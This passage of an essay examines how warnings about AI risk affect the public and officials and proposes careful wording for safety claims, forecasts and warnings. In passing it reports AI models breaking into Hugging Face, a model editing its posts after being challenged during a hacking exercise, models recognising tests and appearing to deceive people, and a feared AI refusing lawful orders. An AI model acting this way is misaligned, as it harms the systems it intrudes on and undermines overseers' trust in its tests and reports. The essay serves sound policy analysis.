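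Tone seems to matter less than content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read articles about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same article without the humanlike language. The wording made little or no difference on most questions.

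A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Lower confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners who warn about AI to win mandatory tests. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times, so that result is more reliable. The articles had no clear effect on whether people expected humans to lose control of AI.

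People who choose to hear a warning may shift their views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject shifted most. This audience was hardly typical, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event.

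Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI risk, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six topics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which stories with a human face appeared to raise concern more.

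Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is an ineffective theme for engaging the public, but their ranking doesn't quite support that, because it shows only that other messages did better. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines shift opinion a little. Nobody checked whether the people who found a message compelling went on to sign a petition. None of these experiments compared different messengers, or the same warning with and without a stated probability, so they offer little help to a scientist deciding whether to give a probability.

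Polls find widespread unease about AI. In spring 2026, 54% of the 1,099 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2026) said they felt cautious about advances in AI, and 47% felt concerned. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But poll respondents don't have to give anything up to support an off switch. When the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, asked people in five countries in 2025 to rank the problems facing them, they put AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

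### What officials believe

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the open letter calling for a pause appeared shortly before the second. The harms and benefits that officials expected from AI did not change detectably, but support for regulating it rose, and a majority of Republicans favoured regulation in the second survey. Perhaps officials had become more aware that they might have to deal with AI, rather than more frightened of it. Most (54%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about it.

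Hatz and colleagues also ran a rare experiment on officials. They gave some officials a prompt about AI's long-term effects, then asked all of them whether AI would be good or bad for the country up to 2100. The prompt had no statistically significant effect. A short survey prompt is a weak test of a warning, but this result is a reason not to assume that officials react as the public does.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found much more alarm in a survey of 111 national security specialists, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Yet only 26% saw a chance of 10% or more that AI would kill over 10 million people before 2050. Many of them must therefore think AI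 could escape human control without causing anything close to the disaster in the extinction warnings. Asked to name the top threats from AI, 72% chose its misuse by adversaries and 39% chose humans gradually ceding decisions to it.

The sample probably leans towards people who already worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey, and the researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks.

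The survey's presenters also oversold its results. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili at the launch event describing respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate of the probability was 33%. The report's foreword states that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

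Surveys of Congress provide little evidence of how its members see the dangers of AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides want a mix of federal and state rules, but this shows who they think should regulate AI, not how dangerous they think it is.

### Whom officials believe

Many of the security specialists distrusted AI companies. Some wrote that companies use talk of AGI to attract investment, and that policymakers can't separate "promotional hype from technical reality". They also complained that the government can't independently test AI systems and so has to rely on the companies.

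Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That is roughly the same share as named experts or web searches. Some lawmakers may therefore be learning about the dangers of AI from an AI company's product.

The only evidence of how legislators respond to in-person warnings is testimony from advocates. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, says it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in just over a year and that more than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its advisers, describes meeting members of all parties. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already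 supporters signed up after a briefing. That rate is impressive, but politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, and signing a statement commits them to very little.

The head of a European think tank that also briefs policymakers gave a gloomier account in 2026. Even after Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos, officials asked in meetings whether it was just hype. They took hacking more seriously but did not start to worry about losing control of AI. Each account suits its author, since ControlAI wants to show that briefings work and the think tank's head was arguing for more funding for them.

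### SB 1047 and the cost of acting

California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, was the first big test of whether warnings about AI catastrophe could produce a law. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued those who broke the rules. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

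Opponents of the bill made three main arguments. The first was that the danger was speculative. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, which is the distraction argument that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The second was that the rules would drive companies out of the state and discourage developers from sharing their models freely. The third was that the cost of training a model was a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

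The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he adopted the third argument, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and did not reject the warning. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No AI catastrophe had happened in between, but the new bill required much less of companies. The burden of the precaution seems to have mattered to Newsom at least as much as whether he believed the forecast.

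### Rivalry with China

Officials in Washington resisted for a different reason. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, the White House adviser who had already said the "doomers" were wrong, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering". He was attacking the company's credibility in the strict sense, by questioning its motives.

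The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). People who reason this way already accept that imperfect alignment is dangerous but think losing to a rival is more dangerous, so better evidence that AI might misbehave would not necessarily change their minds.

Some members of Congress believe AI will become very powerful but show little interest in its risks. *What Washington Says About AGI* counts roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously, including Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who does not discuss the risk of extinction. Persuading lawmakers that AGI is close may simply lead them to support the race to build it.

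### Incidents

Lawmakers of both parties became more vocal about AI during 2026. Nine days after the Mythos announcement, members of a House subcommittee met to discuss AI, and each of them aired their anxieties, according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another worried that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal action, which is close to the opposite of what safety researchers fear.

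OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face drew a more focused response. A Republican and a Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions and called the test behind the break-in "reckless". Hawley had already co-sponsored a bill in 2025 to require federal testing of advanced AI, but the incident gave him specific questions to ask a particular company.

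Bernie Sanders was already a critic of the AI industry when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the proposal. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the list of precursors covers systems people already use. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

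### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The first two themes had done best in Trippenbach and colleagues' test a year earlier.

The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. It still thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, partly because campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because when one party wins nearly everywhere, a group's success depends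 heavily on which races it entered.

Both readings can be true if politicians respond to what they think voters will care about at the next election. Either way, constituents influenced politicians more than forecasts of superintelligence did, and a Congress elected on concerns about jobs and chatbots may not focus on the risk of losing control of AI.

### An essay in Beijing

Also in November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

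The mention of signs already visible suggests that incidents had some influence, along with the older theoretical argument. A sceptic in Washington could reply that China, which trails in AI, has an interest in persuading its rival to slow down. But the essay is also addressed to the party's own officials, and it weakens the American argument that warnings are pointless because Beijing ignores them. That argument would be much weaker if China restricted its own developers.

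### How to tell whether officials' minds have changed

The simplest test would be to repeat the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which stopped collecting answers on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Asking the same people the same questions now could show whether the break-ins had raised their estimates. To measure credibility as well, researchers could send different groups the same warning under different names.

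Votes and public statements are harder to interpret, but officials have more at stake in them. Warnings would appear to have gained credibility if officials who used to dismiss them backed a burdensome precaution against the wishes of their party or donors and cited the warnings as their reason. The evidence would be stronger if they acted before an incident forced them to. Warnings would appear to have lost credibility if former supporters withdrew their support and cited a predicted date that had passed or a harm that never came. Sacks has made this argument about the forecasts, but he was never a supporter.

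A rise in votes for AI safety laws in 2027 won't settle whether warnings change lawmakers' minds, because many of the members voting will be new. The votes of members who serve in both the last Congress and the next one will be better evidence.

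## How should a safety claim, a date and a warning be worded?

Officials weigh a warning against their voters, their rivals and the downsides of acting. A speaker can do little about these but can choose the words. Stem cell researchers wrote their own rules on wording after years of overselling, so their experience is a good place to start.

### The stem cell field's own rules

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, published its first guidelines in 2006. RegMedNet's *Updated guidelines for stem cell science released by ISSCR* describes how 25 people from nine countries expanded them for the 2016 edition, which directly addressed hype. Caulfield was one of the 25. According to the University of Alberta, where he works, the group worried that hype helped sellers of unproven therapies, misdirected research money and distorted doctors'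 decisions.

The society has revised the guidelines since, though ISSCR (2025) explains that its latest update changed only the rules on laboratory models of embryos. The communication rules in ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) include these:

- Scientists should approve publicity about their work before its release, and seek corrections when others misrepresent it.
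- Anyone describing a clinical trial should state the main result that the researchers had decided in advance to measure, and whether the trial achieved it.
- Nobody should call a new treatment "curative" without evidence of complete or permanent relief. Long-term studies must show that treated patients die at about the same rate as people of the same age and sex without the disease.
- Predictions of when a treatment will reach patients, whether regulators will approve it, or what it will do for the economy must be "accurate, circumspect, and restrained".

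The rules on trials and cures are useful because a reader can check whether a scientist has followed them. A journalist who knew the rule about main results would have been wary of the 1990 steroid trial for spinal injuries, because its celebrated benefit was not its main result. The rule on dates is much weaker, because a scientist can follow it without giving a probability or a reason, and can sincerely believe that "within ten years" is restrained.

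There is little evidence that the guidelines changed what researchers say. Trinh and Turner, writing nine years after the 2016 edition, cite no measurement of its effect and still describe exaggeration as a problem. They want universities to assess researchers partly on public outreach and transparent reporting, because a code can't outweigh the rewards for grants and prestigious papers. Someone could test the guidelines by repeating the count of newspaper timelines that Kamenova and Caulfield made for 2010 to 2013. Until then, the case for relying on a voluntary code is weak.

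AI researchers have even less guidance. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, found little published specifically for people who study language models and have to talk to the public. He advises explaining words such as "reason" and "predict", which a general audience takes to imply human thought. A speaker describing the British hacking exercise of July 2026 could apply this advice by saying "The model edited its earlier posts after someone challenged its code" instead of "the model schemed". The first is clearer, and listeners can believe it without deciding what the model intended.

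### What "unlikely" means

US intelligence analysts and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, both publish scales that fix the meaning of probability words.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
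| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The scales use different words for the same probability. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an American analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority, which also differ.

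Readers who haven't seen a scale vary much more. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Different groups gave most words similar numbers, but some readers took "possible" to mean almost no chance and others took it to mean nearly even odds. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) puts the range for "possible" at 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Individuals may disagree even when group averages match. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

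Defining probability terms in a table elsewhere in the document hardly helps. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments by David Budescu and colleagues with the IPCC's terms. The numbers people assigned to the terms matched the official ones poorly, and giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. People also read high probabilities as too low and low ones as too high.

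Readers understand a probability word better when the number is next to it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American scale on 924 people. Some saw the number in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", some could look the scale up, and some saw only the words. Readers' interpretations fitted the scale 66% of the time with the brackets and 32% with words alone. This is strong evidence for including the number, which is easy to do, though understanding a probability better doesn't guarantee a better decision.

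*Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites research showing that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Speakers have a selfish reason to prefer words because vague wording lets a forecaster stay credible after a mistake, much as vague promises about the genome protected the people who made them.

Numbers matter most for unlikely disasters, because the official words make the risk sound negligible. An American analyst would describe a 4% chance as "almost no chance", but few people would board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing.

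Summarising may also distort a number less than a word. Many officials now consult chatbots, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that language models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. If an official asks a chatbot what "a serious possibility" means, the answer may reflect how likely the model rates the danger instead of the probability the author meant.

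### How an international panel states disagreement

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best model of careful wording about AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, which may be partly why so many of them could agree on the text.

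Bengio and colleagues first separate risks with solid evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those whose evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Where experts disagree, they explain what the disagreement is about. On loss of control, for example, experts differ because they have different expectations about how capable future AI will be, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. A lawmaker learns much more from this than from "experts are divided", because it shows which facts to ask about.

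They also give separate figures for separate groups. In one study, AI forecasters gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. An average of 14% would have hidden that disagreement. Each section ends by describing gaps in the evidence, and an asterisk marks references that come from AI companies.

They describe four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to AI that matches people at most mental work, but call all four "plausible" without giving any a probability. A finance ministry can't tell whether to put most of its effort into one scenario or divide it equally among them. The authors may have been unable to agree on numbers, but they could still have published the range of their estimates.

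Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues' February report used research published before December 2025, and five months after it came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) acknowledges that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". The panel plans short updates during the year, and United Nations (2026) announced a full report for 2027.

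### Wording a safety claim

"Our chatbot is safe" can't be checked. A safety claim should name the use, the test, the test's limits and who did the checking. A bank might write the following, in which the figures are fictional:

> In June, the bank's staff tried 300 times to make the chatbot give customers wrong information about fees, and never succeeded. They tested only short conversations in English. Nobody outside the bank has repeated the tests.

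A chatbot that gives a wrong answer 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 independent attempts (0.99^300), so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. If the bank's customers start 10,000 conversations a day, that rate could mean almost 100 wrong answers daily. The claim should therefore include the number of attempts.

The calculation also assumes that customers behave like testers. Bengio and colleagues warn that the results of such attacks depend on who the testers are, the number of attempts they make and the tools the model can use. Finding no problem doesn't show that the risk is low. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so developers should state whether the model showed signs of recognising the test.

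Developers sometimes have to report that a test was inconclusive. In 2025, several said they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Their wording was accurate, but readers can easily misread "we could not rule it out" as "the model can do it". Adding "Our tests have not shown that it can, either" would help.

No experiment seems to have tested whether lawmakers trust a claim more when they are told who checked it. The support for naming the checker comes from cases, especially Claude Mythos, where outside testers settled in weeks much of what critics and Anthropic had been arguing about. The evidence for stating limits is better, since people rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own work.

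### Wording a date

A forecaster should say exactly what she expects to happen, give a spread of dates and explain what they depend on. Here is a fictional example:

> We think there is a 10% chance that AI will be able to run a pharmaceutical trial without human staff by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2050. Our early dates depend on AI agents continuing to improve at the rate of the past two years. We will publish a new estimate every January and leave the old ones on the same page.

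The 10% date comes first because it matters most to a government that needs several years to prepare. The forecaster should also keep her most likely year out of the title, as the fate of *AI 2027* shows.

Giving the reason for a date lets readers notice a mistake early. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete with 80% success was doubling about every seven months. If this continued, AI would complete projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, and projects lasting days by the end of the decade. Those dates were too late, since by December 2026 agents were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But a reader who knew the assumption could already see it failing that July, when the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months.

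The evidence for giving a range is fairly good, though it comes from short experiments such as the one on an imaginary vaccine. The evidence for promising to publish revisions is weaker. Experiments suggest that people respect researchers who criticise their own work, but newspapers misreported the AI Futures Project's revisions even though it published them carefully. Anyone who checked its record could still see that the newspapers were wrong.

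### Wording a warning

A warning should state a probability and a time period, because "AI could cause a catastrophe" is true at almost any probability above zero. It should also state the cost of acting, because an official who knows only the probability can't tell whether the precaution is worth taking.

People who issue warnings seldom say what would change their minds. If the officials behind the 1976 swine flu programme had announced in March that they would stockpile the vaccine and use it only if the virus spread beyond Fort Dix by September, they could have changed course without looking foolish.

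Finally, the speaker should disclose any personal interest and how large it is. Jesse Gelsinger's consent form disclosed an interest but not its size. Disclosure may lose some trust immediately, because people readily distrust research with commercial ties. But a journalist may later uncover an interest that the speaker didn't disclose, which did WHO great harm after the 2009 pandemic.

The evidence for these four rules varies. Weather researchers have found that people are more likely to follow a warning that includes a probability. The advice about costs follows from arithmetic, and no one appears to have tested its effect on officials. The advice about interests and stopping points is based on a few well-documented failures.

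### Commitments that need no date

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree what to do if it does. An if-then commitment requires that if an AI model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model until they are. Karnofsky (2024) gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model can advise a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may release it only in forms that reliably keep determined users from getting that advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it.

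Karnofsky calls the triggering ability a tripwire. People who expect that ability soon can sign the commitment because they think it will bring safeguards, and people who doubt the ability will ever come can sign because they expect the commitment to require little more than tests.

Knowing when a model has reached the tripwire is difficult. The ideal experiment would have novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody can allow. Testers can use harmless laboratory tasks instead, but these take a long time. Biology quizzes are quicker, and a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may still be of little use to a novice. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

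Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) assessed its results. The policy had led the company to build filters against weapons advice and switch on stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish safety plans. But the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

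In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in one company holding back "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe another flaw. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it into expensive safeguards or a pause.

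A footnote to Anthropic's pledge also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them, but many people had understood the pledge as binding, and some lost trust in the company when it dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, still prefer an honest weaker commitment to a strong one that a company won't keep. Anthropic now sets public goals, grades its own progress towards them and publishes regular reports on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, also has rules for outside review, but Williams and Freund found that the February version required such reviews only in narrow circumstances.

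A harsher critique, the LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that someone writing tripwires in 2020 would have included AI that appears to deceive people. Models have since done this, and no company paused. But nobody had signed such a commitment, so the post is better evidence that people's alarm fades than that companies broke their word.

Anthropic's experience suggests that an if-then commitment shifts the argument from dates to tests. Such a commitment is more likely to hold if someone other than the developer runs the test, the required action is manageable or binds every competitor, and any exceptions are in the main text. Most of the evidence comes from one company, but it includes real safeguards that Anthropic credits to the commitment.

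### A warning rewritten

Suppose a campaigner tells a state's water regulator, "Within two years AI will let any teenager shut off our water. We must act now." The memo below makes the same case more carefully. Its people, tests and figures are fictional.

A memo to a state water regulator about AI-assisted attacks on water treatment plants could read: "We estimate a 4% chance (1 in 25) that, in the next three years, an attacker using AI will cut off a large city's water for at least two days. Our six reviewers' estimates ranged from 1% to 9%. The evidence is thin. In tests, an AI agent took control of a replica plant in one of ten attempts, with some human help. We know of no successful attack on a real plant in this state. We recommend that the 40 largest plants install manual controls that work when their computers fail. This would cost $12 million, and we think it would halve the risk.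 A two-day failure would cost about $900 million, so the controls would prevent an average loss of $18 million. They are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above about 2.7%, but two of our reviewers think it is lower than that. The state university will repeat the replica test every three months. If an agent succeeds without human help in three of ten attempts, plants should disconnect their controls from the internet within 30 days. We will withdraw our recommendation if inspectors find that most plants already have working manual controls. We will publish a new estimate every six months, alongside this one. Two of us work for a company that sells security tests to water utilities and could gain about $1 million in business from this plan."

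The memo is less dramatic than the campaigner's warning, but much easier to argue with. A regulator who accepts everything in it except the 4%, and puts the risk at 1%, can work out that the controls aren't worth the money. The memo also leaves out the phrase "almost no chance", which the American scale would attach to a 4% risk.

Its weakest number is the 4%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. It therefore gives the reviewers' range and describes the evidence as thin. The IPCC similarly distinguishes how likely something is from how confident its scientists are in the evidence. Leaving out the number would make it harder for the regulator to see how much depends on the judgement, without making the judgement any firmer.

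### Does caution cost too much?

Campaigners may object that people ignore careful warnings, and overstatement does work with some audiences. Grant applications with more promotional language are more likely to be funded, and a one-sided message about nuclear power won more support for it than a balanced one did.

Press releases whose claims matched the evidence got as much newspaper coverage as those whose claims did not. People seem to respond more to concrete subjects, such as jobs and children, than to extinction. A speaker can describe a hospital without running water in detail and still put the chance at 4%. Exaggeration probably helps someone who needs one vote next week more than someone who will face the same committee for years, but no experiment has followed a speaker for that long.

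AI researchers have suffered for broken promises before. Wilson recounts that in 1973 James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had nowhere produced the major impact its supporters had promised. The computer scientist James Hendler lists cuts in American government funding during the 1970s among the causes of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when money and interest dried up. His other causes, cheaper computers and researchers' neglect of their own successes, had little to do with hype. Wilson thinks moderation does the field little harm compared with another collapse, but concedes that one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change what the public expects. Each researcher therefore has an excuse to leave moderation to others.

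A good objection is that understatement also damages credibility. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the IPCC should routinely use the category "more likely than not", which it had reduced to an option in a footnote of its guidance. Courts often decide cases on that standard. If scientists speak up only when they are at least 66% sure, a judge may conclude that they have nothing to say about a claim that is probably true.

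People who work on AI can make the same mistake. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics looked cautious but were badly wrong, and anyone who planned around their figures had less time to prepare. Lowering every estimate to avoid looking alarmist is as much a calibration error as raising every estimate. When the harm is large and the precaution is easy to take, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.
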